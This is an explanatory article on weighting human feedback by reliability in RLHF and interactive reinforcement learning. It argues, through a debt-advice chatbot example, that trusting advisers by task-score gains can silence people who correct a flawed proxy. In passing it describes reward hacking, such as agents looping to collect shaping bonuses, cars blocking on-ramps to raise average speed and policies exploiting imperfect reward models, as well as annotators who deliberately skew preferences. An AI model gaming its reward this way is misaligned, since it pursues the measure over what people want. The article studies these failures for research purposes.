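# Judging human feedback by whether it raises task scores, and when this is circular

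## What it means to weight human feedback by reliability

Weighting feedback by reliability means letting some people's advice, ratings or labels count for more than others' when a machine-learning system learns from several people. Engineers do it in robotics, crowdsourcing and the training of language models, usually because some people are better at the job than others.

Suppose a charity is tuning a chat assistant that answers questions about household debt, and five people compare its draft replies. Two are paid per comparison and click without reading much. The third has advised debtors for twenty years. The fourth works for a lender and would like the assistant to steer people towards consolidation loans. The fifth, a former court clerk, reads everything and keeps making the same complaint. The charity measures the assistant by the share of users who press a button marked "this helped",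 and frightened users press it when a reply soothes them. A reply that tells them to open the court's letter tonight gets fewer presses, but the clerk thinks it does them more good.

Discounting feedback from the clickers and the lender's employee seems easy. The clerk's feedback is harder to weigh, because the charity would naturally decide whom to trust using the same number she objects to.

### Rewards, policies and reward models

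In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Designers often write the rule for the reward in advance, for example by giving plus one for reaching the exit of a maze and minus one for hitting a wall.

A policy is a system's way of behaving, described by the probability of each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply. Najar and Chetouani (2020) explain in their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* that the standard measure of a policy's quality is the reward it collects over the long run.

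Nobody can write down a reward rule for "a good answer about debt". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. People rank outputs; the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output; the developer trains a reward model on the combined rankings; and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its outputs score higher on that reward model. Developers usually apply reliability weights in the second step.

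A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, with the aim of predicting which of two replies people would prefer. The usual assumption, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

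Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. During the final step, developers penalise the policy for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise it can learn to exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model.

Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also train reward models on ratings, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed attempt, descriptions of which features are good or bad, and preferences between such descriptions. Here, a *source* is any person, group or device that gives a learning system feedback, such as advice, ratings or labels. An *annotator* is a source paid or recruited to label or compare examples.

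### What is wrong with counting everyone equally

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes equal weighting as the common default in tuning language models. Equal weighting is simple, and nobody has to explain to an annotator why her judgments count for less than someone else's. It would also work well if every source made occasional random errors at the same rate, because the errors would tend to cancel out. Metz and colleagues recount that early RLHF research simulated human error in roughly this way, by flipping a fixed 10 per cent of the labels.

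Real crowds are less uniform. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that a language model appeared to have written. The figure was 60 per cent among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such answers. These percentages may not carry over to preference data, because choosing between two replies is a different task from writing a paragraph, but crowdworkers have an incentive to work quickly in both.

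Mistakes that annotators share are worse than carelessness, because they bias the result in one direction instead of adding random noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data. Doubling the number of annotators who share such a bias only makes the wrong result look more certain. In the debt case, four people who like confident prose can outvote the one who knows the filing deadline.

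Some sources give dishonest feedback to move the result. Hao and Duan give the example of a user who rates a reply 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale, whatever he really thinks of it, because extreme ratings move the average furthest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under one published method of combining preferences, a single dishonest source can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily poor. The source claims a very strong preference about some feature of the outputs that matters to nobody, which pulls the policy away from what the others want. This is a worst case, and an ordinary lender's employee will not find the strategy by accident. But full protection also limits how good the policy can be. They show that any method which never rewards lying can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the best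 achievable average benefit, where k is the number of sources, so five sources could get at most a fifth of it.

The choice of weights can change the results a lot in practice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Deciding whom to count, which a developer might regard as data cleaning, can therefore determine what the model learns to treat as harmful, though these changes do not establish that the new verdicts were the right ones.

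The evidence that unequal weights help is mixed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of 227 annotators on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Annotators below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few examples, so their low scores reflected a lack of data more than bad judgment. Training with the estimates raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. With another base model, it lowered the win rate slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The method also discards comparisons that it infers to be ties, so neither result can be attributed to the weights alone.

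### The weighted average

A *reliability weight* is the number that sets how much one source's feedback counts. In its general form, which Hao and Duan use for preferences, the combined feedback on an item is

F = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where fᵢ is the feedback from source i and wᵢ is that source's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain average, and setting one to 0 removes that source altogether.

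In one comparison from the debt case, five people each give a probability that a blunt reply (open the letter tonight) is better than a soothing one. The two clickers say 0.5 each. The debt adviser finds both replies accurate and the soothing one a little better written, and says 0.4. The lender's employee says 0 and the clerk says 0.9. Equal weights give 0.46, so the soothing reply wins narrowly. Changing only the weights can reverse this. If the clickers are cut to a weight of 0.2 each and the lender's employee to 0.1, while the adviser and the clerk stay at 1, the result rises to 0.60 and the blunt reply wins. If the charity cuts the clerk to 0.1 as well, the result falls to 0.43 and the assistant learns to soothe.

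The reward model can also account for reliability. In a version Liu and colleagues describe, each source has a number, β, that multiplies the gap between the two scores in the preference formula above. When the gap is one point, a source with β = 0 chooses at random, while a source with β = 3 picks the higher-scoring reply about 95 per cent of the time. The simplest version gives each source the same β for every topic, which is crude because the debt adviser may be excellent on court procedure and ordinary on tone. It also assumes that everybody is trying to report a single set of true scores. If a careful source wants something different from the rest, her choices would fit those scores badly, and her estimated β would tend to be low, like a clicker's.

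### Where the weights come from

In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told things. The idea that such a system should also assess its advisers is nearly as old. Later researchers built a framework on McCarthy's proposal, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps, from requesting advice to "judging the value of the advice". To judge advice, the system needs something to compare it with.

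One candidate is the *task score*, the number people use to measure a system's performance, such as total reward in a game, accuracy on a test set, or the charity's count of button presses. The task score is very often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order the true objective would. Such a proxy can still be useful early in training, when outputs that score well tend to be good. Under strong optimisation, the system starts to produce unusual outputs whose scores no longer reflect their quality. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues find the same weakness in all the main training signals for language models. A reward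 model reduces many people's values to one number, an AI judge passes on its own biases, and an automatic test of a final answer doesn't check how the model reached it.

Developers can check a source against three things:

- **The task score.** *Score-based trust* sets a source's weight by whether the task score rises when the system follows its feedback.
- **The other sources.** *Agreement-based trust* sets the weight by how well a source's answers match everyone else's, which is roughly how Huang and colleagues arrived at their estimates.
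- **Questions with known answers.** A *known-answer question*, also called a gold or seed question, is a test item whose answer the tester already has, and sources gain or lose weight by how they do on such items.

Known-answer questions often work as a gate, giving feedback a weight of either 1 or 0. In a crowdsourcing study that *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes, the researchers hid items with expert-verified answers among the ordinary ones and excluded workers who agreed with the experts less than 30 per cent of the time. A less demanding check tests only whether annotators are paying attention, not how well they judge. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) reports placing three items in each batch of 30 posts that told the annotator which label to choose, and discarding the whole batch if the annotator failed two of the three.

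Each check depends on somebody's standard. Coyne points out that gold labels from a system's designers measure how well an annotator reproduces the designers' own views, and that agreement among annotators is a sensible test only if they are all aiming at the same target. The court clerk could do badly on all three checks. Following her advice lowers the number of button presses, her ratings differ from most of the others', and if the charity's managers wrote the gold answers with the button in mind, she will get some of those wrong. The lender's employee might also do badly, for different reasons, and nobody could distinguish the two from the weights alone.

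### Advice about means and advice about ends

The debt adviser and the clerk differ in what their advice is about. *Advice about means* is feedback on how to reach a goal that everyone takes as given. Najar and Chetouani report that the first working advice-taking program played cards, and that people supplied it with concepts, rules and rules of thumb. Suppose one of them tells it to get rid of its high cards early. The rules of the game define winning, and the adviser accepts them. If the program wins more often after taking the tip, that is good evidence for the tip and some evidence that the adviser is reliable.

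*Advice about ends* is feedback on what the goal should be, including the complaint that the task score is wrong. Suppose engineers train self-driving cars to maximise average speed, as a proxy for smooth traffic. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that the cars could then learn to block the on-ramps. Someone objects that the drivers stuck on the ramp matter too. Letting them in may well lower the average speed, so this person's advice is bad by the task score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat preferences that conflict with the designer's reward as grounds for correcting it, whereas a system that graded its advisers by average speed would take them as a reason to ignore the person who gave them.

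The two kinds of advice can take the same form. When a source marks the blunt reply as better, the comparison alone doesn't show whether she means that it states the deadline correctly or that the charity should care less about the button.

It also matters why the charity asked five people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule the clerk. They may provide evidence about some fact, such as what helps people in debt, and then the charity has to weigh her complaint on its merits. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the people the system will affect. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have that kind of authority, but a representative group might, and its members would not have to prove themselves accurate before their views counted.

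Liu and colleagues make a similar point from statistics. They argue that researchers have to decide what to estimate before asking how to estimate people's preferences well. They could estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, a separate answer for each person, or some compromise that holds up under disagreement. Researchers who use reliability weights can make this choice without noticing, since the weights measure distance from a standard that somebody has already picked. They should therefore ask when a rule for finding good advisers also determines what counts as good.

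## Methods that trust advice when scores rise after it

Methods that trust advice when scores rise after it come largely from robot learning, where the reward often arrives only at the end of a task. An arm that earns 100 points for grasping a cup, and loses a point for every other move, has to find the grasp by accident before it can learn much. A person can give it far more to learn from by saying "right" or "wrong" after each move. But people misjudge what the arm can reach or lose track of the task, so engineers wanted a way to use the comments without trusting all of them, and they already had the reward to check the comments against.

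### Advice as extra reward

The obvious way to use a comment is to add it to the ordinary reward, as plus one for "right" and minus one for "wrong". But extra rewards can backfire. In a well-known case, researchers teaching an agent (the program that acts and learns) to ride a bicycle gave it a bonus for progress towards a destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

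Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, moving from a situation with potential 3 to one with potential 5 gives a bonus of 2, and moving back gives a bonus of −2, so a loop adds nothing. The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole run. If every finishing situation has a potential of zero, the total bonus depends only on where the run began, so it can't make a bad route look better than a good one. The same cancellation happens when γ is below 1. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart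 from rescaling all of it, can lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

A person can supply the potentials by giving high numbers to situations that look promising to her. Good numbers speed up learning, while bad ones slow it down. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn that designers need knowledge of the task to avoid bad ones. Whatever the numbers, the reward alone determines which policy is best, which is a strong protection against a careless or dishonest adviser. For the same reason, if the debt charity used the court clerk's views as potentials, she could change how quickly the assistant learned to soothe people, but not whether soothing them was the best policy.

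### Trust that fades with time

Other methods leave the reward alone and let comments influence only the choice of action. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built a system called TAMER, which learns to predict how much a person would approve of each action. They then combined it with ordinary reinforcement learning, under the name TAMER+RL. One version, TAMER-P, takes the action the person would like best with probability p, and otherwise lets the agent choose for itself. Another, TAMER-W, picks the action with the highest value of

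Q(s, a) + w × H(s, a)

where Q is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward from action a in situation s, H is the predicted approval, and w sets how much the approval counts. Both p and w shrink as training goes on.

Discounting advice on a schedule makes sense if the agent will eventually know more than its teacher. However, the discount depends on elapsed time rather than the quality of the advice. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz objected in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020) that such a schedule discounts good feedback along with bad.

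### Policy Shaping

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, with no conversion into reward. Their algorithm, Advise, describes a source by one number, C, the probability that a comment is consistent with the best policy. If d is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is good is

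C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, if the action is initially as likely to be good as bad. Each piece of feedback on a good action is an approval with probability C and a disapproval with probability 1 − C, and these probabilities swap for a bad action. An approval and a disapproval therefore cancel, so five approvals and three disapprovals count the same as two approvals.

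When d = 2 and C = 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.2 it gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. The same two approvals are therefore strong evidence for the action when C = 0.8 and against it when C = 0.2. When C = 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any d, so the comments make no difference.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a robot can go left or right, and only one is best. Based on its own experience, left has a 70 per cent chance of being best. A source with C = 0.8 has twice approved of going right. The combined probability that right is best is 87 per cent. If C were 0.2, it would be under 3 per cent.

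The result depends heavily on both the value of C and what C means. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the best policy for the given reward, and that errors arise between what she means to say and what the agent receives. The model therefore cannot represent someone who says exactly what she means but wants a different policy. It also treats every comment as independent evidence, so ten comments that repeat one misunderstanding move the result as far as ten separate judgments would.

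Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher with correct answers that a person had written beforehand. A score of zero meant that a method did no better than learning without comments. When the teacher commented correctly on every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and the best of the three other methods scored 0.58. When comments were rarer or less accurate, Advise did about as well as learning without comments, or better, while each of the other methods did worse than that in at least one test. With comments on half the moves, right 80 per cent of the time, a method much like TAMER-W scored higher than Advise in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13) but lower in Frogger. Turning comments into extra reward caused the bicycle problem again, as agents went round in endless loops in Frogger unless the extra rewards were very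 small.

In these comparisons, the experimenters gave Advise the true value of C. In another test, they gave it 0.55 when the true value was 0.8, and the comments hardly helped. Giving it 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues caution that too high a value can produce a worse policy, especially when comments are rare. Since nobody knows C for a real person in advance, they proposed estimating it during learning.

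### Estimating trust from the agent's own experience

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, did this, and extended Advise to several sources at once. Their method alternates between two calculations. It works out how likely each action is to be the best one, given the comments, the current estimate of C and what the agent has learned from reward. It then re-estimates C as the share of the source's comments that were probably correct:

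new C = (P₁ × approvals + P₀ × disapprovals) / (approvals + disapprovals)

where P₁ is the probability that the action is best and P₀ is the probability that it isn't.

Suppose a source has approved of a move three times and disapproved of it once, and C starts at 0.5. If the agent's own experience implies a 90 per cent chance that the move is best, the new C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4, which is 0.7. If it implies a 10 per cent chance, the new C is 0.3. Later rounds push the two estimates further apart. The source's feedback is the same in both cases, so the agent's rewards determine whether it trusts her. If there are two moves and the agent has learned nothing about them yet, each has a 50 per cent chance of being best, and C stays at 0.5 whatever she says.

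The method averages these local estimates into one C for each source, giving more weight to situations that the source has commented on often and where the agent has learned large reward values. It then multiplies the evidence from all the sources.

Yamagata and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man with eight simulated sources whose true values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates settled close to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every source. In tests with one source at a time, a hostile source with C = 0.2 helped about as much as a source with C = 0.8, because a yes-or-no answer that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right, once the agent knows which it is.

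The simulated sources took their right answers from an agent that had already learned the game from the same reward, so their true reliability was, by construction, their agreement with that reward. The experiment is good evidence that the method can measure this agreement, but it couldn't have revealed a source who was right to disagree. In the debt case, a clerk who regularly prefers replies that earn fewer button presses would end up with a C below 0.5. The method would then count her approval of the blunt reply in favour of the soothing one, which is worse for her than being ignored.

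Yamagata and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that a low estimate may indicate a fault in the source or the set-up, and that a manager could respond by reviewing the reward function. This is a sensible use of the estimate, but the algorithm keeps reversing the comments in the meantime.

Two of the same researchers continued this work in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025). Their method keeps a range of plausible values for C instead of a single estimate, which helps when comments are scarce. It requests comments only on the moves where the agent's uncertainty is highest. It still uses the policy learned from reward as its starting estimate of which action is best.

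They tested it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated sources who were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. The task was to keep blood glucose within a target range. For one virtual adult, an agent without feedback did this 60.6 per cent of the time during training. Asking about random moves raised the figure to 80.4 per cent, and asking about uncertain moves raised it to 88.6. For a virtual child, the figure rose from 36.7 to 54.4 per cent. Doctors widely accept this goal, so a source whose advice keeps pushing glucose out of range is probably mistaken. In a separate Pac-Man test, using the true value of C worked better than estimating it, so a designer who has good independent information about a source should use it.

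### How REPaIR keeps, discards or reverses a comment

Advise and its successors give each source one number for the whole task, but mistakes often cluster. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot's joints can bend. Her advice will be bad near the limits and perfectly good elsewhere. Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), therefore sets trust separately for each situation and action. It works like this:

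1. The agent makes one complete attempt at the task, called an episode, and stores every situation, action and comment along the way.
2. It adds up the reward for the episode. For each stored step, it keeps the highest total from any episode that included that step.
3. It rescales these best totals so that the lowest on record becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. An approval gets the rescaled number as its trust. A disapproval gets one minus that number.
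5. If the trust reaches an upper threshold, REPaIR keeps the comment. If it is at or below a lower threshold, REPaIR reverses the comment. Anything in between becomes zero, which means no comment at all.

The thresholds depend on the learning method that REPaIR is helping. For TAMER-P they were 0.05 and 0.85. Suppose the best totals on record run from 0 to 100. Comments then fare as follows:

| Best total seen with the step | If the source approves | If the source disapproves |
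|---|---|---|
| 100 | trust 1, kept | trust 0, turned into approval |
| 90 | trust 0.9, kept | trust 0.1, discarded |
| 50 | trust 0.5, discarded | trust 0.5, discarded |
| 10 | trust 0.1, discarded | trust 0.9, kept |
| 0 | trust 0, turned into disapproval | trust 1, kept |

When a source disapproves of a step on the best-scoring path, REPaIR gives the comment a trust of 0 and passes it on as approval. For steps at either end of the table, the result is the same whether the source approved or disapproved. For steps in between, a comment gets through under these thresholds only if it agrees with the score. The thresholds for Policy Shaping were looser, at 0.05 and 0.35, so a source could overrule the score for steps in the middle of the range, but not for the best or worst ones.

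The score also measures the value of single steps only roughly. Every step gets credit for the best episode it appeared in, so a wasted move in the highest-scoring episode looks good until the agent gets a higher score without it.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that REPaIR requires a correct reward function. They define correct feedback as feedback that leads to the best policy for that reward, and they cite earlier work showing that an agent with an imperfect teacher and no other information can't tell which behaviour people want. If the reward is correct, a complaint about the best path must be a mistake, so reversing it is reasonable. That assumption is much easier to accept for grasping a cup than for the charity's button.

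### What REPaIR achieved

In the main test, which was simulated, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. It gained 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing wrongly, and lost 1 for any other move. The experimenters varied the share of situations in which the source commented correctly, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. At each level, they compared REPaIR, with one fixed trust setting, against the same learning method without REPaIR at ten trust settings.

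REPaIR matched or beat most of the ten settings at all six levels for Policy Shaping, and at five of the six for TAMER-P and TAMER-W. The exception for both TAMER methods was perfect feedback, where a filter that rejects some comments will discard good ones. At that level, TAMER-W with REPaIR did worse than six of the ten settings and better than only one. REPaIR did best with mediocre sources, beating all ten settings of both TAMER-W and Policy Shaping when 40 per cent of situations had correct comments.

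These figures compare REPaIR with guessing how far to trust a source, not with ignoring the source. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR beat plain reinforcement learning only when at least 60 per cent of situations had correct comments, or 80 per cent with TAMER-P. So although REPaIR can reverse bad advice, doing so gained little here, and most of the benefit with poor sources came from limiting the damage.

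They also tested the method on a physical robot arm, which learned to grasp a cup on a table. An object detector gave feedback on whether the gripper was getting closer to the cup, but in a quarter of positions the arm completely hid the cup from it. Policy Shaping with REPaIR averaged a score of 1788.3, compared with 1680.2 when trust was fixed at 0.8 and 1026.7 when it was fixed at 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The test does show that the method can run on a real machine. It is also close to an ideal case for score-based trust, because holding the cup was clearly the goal and the robot could detect whether it had succeeded by checking whether its gripper had closed completely.

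*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) applies the best-episode rule to advice about what to do next. It also treats inconsistency and visible hesitation as signs of unreliable advice. It measures inconsistency by how often the person has recommended the same action in the same situation, and hesitation by response time and facial movement. The algorithm sets trust to the lowest of the three numbers, so a poor task score is enough to lower trust in advice that someone gives promptly and consistently.

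The test used a small simulated grid where the advice was wrong in one square. When the wrong advice varied, judging it by both consistency and scores helped the agent learn significantly faster than a method that simply gave more weight to the agent's own choices over time. When the source repeated the same wrong advice, using both gave no visible advantage. Scores can reveal bad advice only after the agent has found something better, which may take a long time if it keeps following the advice. Adding simulated signs of hesitation fixed this, but only because the simulated adviser hesitated when it was wrong. It would not help with people who are wrong but confident.

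### High scorers are not always good teachers

If advice is judged by reward, it seems natural to take it from whoever earns the most. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) examined this idea with simulated robots that learned to wipe a table that had a cup on it. The robots could finish the job by a short route or a longer one. The researchers let 100 robots learn alone, then picked three with different habits as possible teachers. One had nearly always taken the short route and earned the most reward, 333 points over its training. Another had explored both routes about equally and finished with −13.

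Learners advised by this all-rounder improved faster and earned more reward than those advised by the top scorer. The top scorer had never visited some of the situations the learners got into, so it had no useful advice to give there. Cruz and colleagues recommend choosing the teacher whose experience is most evenly spread. Three teachers in one small task can't establish a general rule, but they show that a teacher with a higher score can give worse advice. The study still judged the advice by how much reward the learners earned.

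The same experiments show why engineers want filters. When a teacher gave advice about a quarter of the time and 80 per cent of it was right, learners did about as well as they would have alone. When 95 per cent was right, they did almost as well as with perfect advice. These learners had no way to tell good advice from bad, whereas Griffith and colleagues had given Advise its teacher's accuracy rate so that it could discount the comments accordingly.

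### Weighting many experts by their losses

The most general rule of this kind comes from learning theory. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, introduce it with an investor who listens to several experts each morning and has to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The investor goes with the side that has more total weight, and in the evening cuts the weight of every expert who was wrong. In the general version each source i has a cost mᵢ in each round, between −1 and 1, and the update is

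new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − η × mᵢ)

where η, at most ½, controls how fast weights change. The learner follows one source each round, picked at random with a probability proportional to its weight.

This rule comes with a guarantee about *regret*, the difference between the learner's total cost and the total cost of the single best source, which the learner could identify only in hindsight. With n sources, the expected regret is at most

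η × (sum of the sizes of the best source's costs) + (ln n) / η

With five sources, 1,000 rounds and η = 0.04, the learner's total loss exceeds the best source's by at most about 80, or 0.08 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, a smaller η brings this bound below 0.01 per round. The proof tracks the total weight of all the sources. That total shrinks whenever the learner incurs a loss, but it can't fall below the weight of the best source, which shrinks slowly because that source has incurred little loss. The learner's loss therefore can't be much larger than the best source's. The proof doesn't require the sources to be honest or independent, and it holds even if an opponent who knows the weights chooses the losses.

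The guarantee covers only the loss that the learner measures. Suppose the debt charity assigns each source a loss of 1 whenever its preferred reply fails to win a button press, and sets η to 0.1. If the clerk's choices fail 30 more times than those of the lender's employee, her weight falls to about 4 per cent of the employee's. The regret bound would still hold, and the charity would win nearly as many button presses as its best source.

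Using the rule also requires knowing how well every source's advice performs in every round, including advice the learner didn't follow. This is easy for share price predictions, but the charity sees only how a user responds to the reply it sent, so it would have to estimate how well the other advice would have done.

### Recent methods for machine advisers and missing rewards

Much of the newest work concerns advice from language models, which is easy to get but often wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model writes a simple program that recommends actions in small grid puzzles. The agent learns from the program which situations look promising, but can still choose other actions. Even when the experimenters made the advice much worse, the agent learned faster than one without help. As in potential-based shaping, the advice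 guides the agent's search, but the reward determines what it ultimately learns to do.

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent consults a language model only when it predicts that the advice will be worth the cost. The experiments also check whether the model repeats a wrong answer when the agent asks again or rephrases the question. This matters for any method that, like Advise, counts repeated comments as independent evidence. The agent in Asmar and Kochenderfer's *Learning to Trust* (2025) also decides when to ask for a suggestion. It keeps a probability for each type of adviser it might have and updates these probabilities as suggestions arrive.

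Some tasks have no reward to check advice against, so designers need a substitute. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) trains a classifier on a small set of comments known to be correct, then uses it to filter later comments and reverse some of them. Agents could then learn with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong, provided the errors were random. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) raises the trust placed in a trainer when that trainer agrees with the group's weighted verdict.

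Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn the reward and which sources to trust at the same time. They use the preference formula with a separate β for each source, and allow β to be negative. The method treats a source with a positive β as reliable, ignores one with a β near zero, and reverses the choices of one with a negative β. They point out that each source's apparent quality depends on the reward learned so far. If the learned reward and every β changed sign together, the model would fit the data equally well, so the data alone can't determine which sources are hostile.

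The system starts by trusting all sources equally, so the larger group sets the direction of the learned reward, and later updates reinforce that direction. Hosseini and colleagues simulated this 200 times for each mix of sources. The system learned the right direction in every run with three reliable sources and one hostile one. When three sources were hostile and only one was reliable, it always learned the wrong direction, trusted the hostile sources and reversed the reliable source's choices.

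## When trust based on scores replaces human values with the score

Weighting sources by score is reasonable when the score is right, as REPaIR assumes it is. The debt charity can't assume this, because it asked people to compare replies partly out of concern that a count of button presses might miss something. If it weights those people by the same count, it may ignore the ones who noticed what the count missed.

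### The argument

The argument against score-based trust in such cases has four steps:

1. Developers consult people partly because the task score may be wrong.
2. Under score-based trust, a source gains weight when following her advice raises the task score, and loses weight when it lowers the score.
3. Advice that corrects the score will often lower it.
4. The sources best placed to correct the score therefore tend to lose weight.

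In the debt case, the clerk prefers the reply that tells people to open the court's letter. When the assistant follows her advice, the number of presses falls, so the charity gives her feedback less weight. The assistant then goes back to soothing people and the number of presses rises, which seems to confirm that the charity was right to discount her feedback.

The charity's procedure is circular because it settles a dispute about the button by counting button presses. The clerk claims that presses are a poor guide to whether users are better off. Her advice would lower the count if she were right, but it could also lower the count if blunt replies did users no good, so the fall in presses is not evidence against her claim. The charity may still reach the correct verdict, but only if the button happens to be a good measure, which is the point in dispute.

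Filtering out ordinary noise doesn't cause this problem. The clickers choose more or less at random, so their choices have no steady effect on presses or on users' welfare, and the charity loses nothing by ignoring them. The clerk's choices systematically go against the button presses because she has noticed a fault in the button. More data makes her position worse, because the charity might attribute the lower count to chance after 50 comparisons, but after 50,000 it will be confident that her advice reduces presses.

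### Four sources and two possible cases

Suppose a system starts by giving equal weight to four sources, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan. Following Ana's advice raises the task score by 4 points, Ben's raises it by 3, Carla's raises it by 1, and Dan's leaves it unchanged. Their advice also affects how far the system does what people want, labeled "value" in the table. The effects on value match the effects on the score in case A and run in the opposite order in case B.

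| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Average with equal weights | Average when weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on score | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Effect on value, case A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Effect on value, case B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |

An engineer now sets each source's weight equal to her effect on the score, giving weights of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 8. The average effect on the score becomes (4×4 + 3×3 + 1×1 + 0×0) / 8, or 3.25. In case A, value rises by the same amount. In case B, the average effect on value becomes (4×0 + 3×1 + 1×3 + 0×4) / 8, or 0.75, less than half the average under equal weights.

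The engineer's record of scores is the same whether Dan is a clicker whose advice does nothing, as in case A, or the clerk, as in case B. Running the system for longer would only make the same figures more precise.

### The covariance rule

A short formula gives the change in value for any set of weights. Let w be a source's weight and v the effect of her advice on value. The weighted average of v is the mean of w × v divided by the mean of w. Subtracting the plain average, mean(v), gives

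change in average value = [mean(w × v) − mean(w) × mean(v)] / mean(w)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of w and v, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. So

change in average value = Cov(w, v) / mean(w)

In case A, the products of weight and value are 16, 9, 1 and 0, with a mean of 6.5. Subtracting the mean weight times the mean value, 2 × 2, leaves a covariance of 2.5, and dividing by the mean weight gives a gain of 1.25. In case B, the products are 0, 3, 3 and 0, so the covariance is −2.5 and the loss is 1.25.

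Biologists know this as the Price equation, after George Price, who used it to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In that setting, the weight is an animal's number of offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation to learning algorithms and stresses that it only divides a change into parts. It can't predict whether a particular weighting will help.

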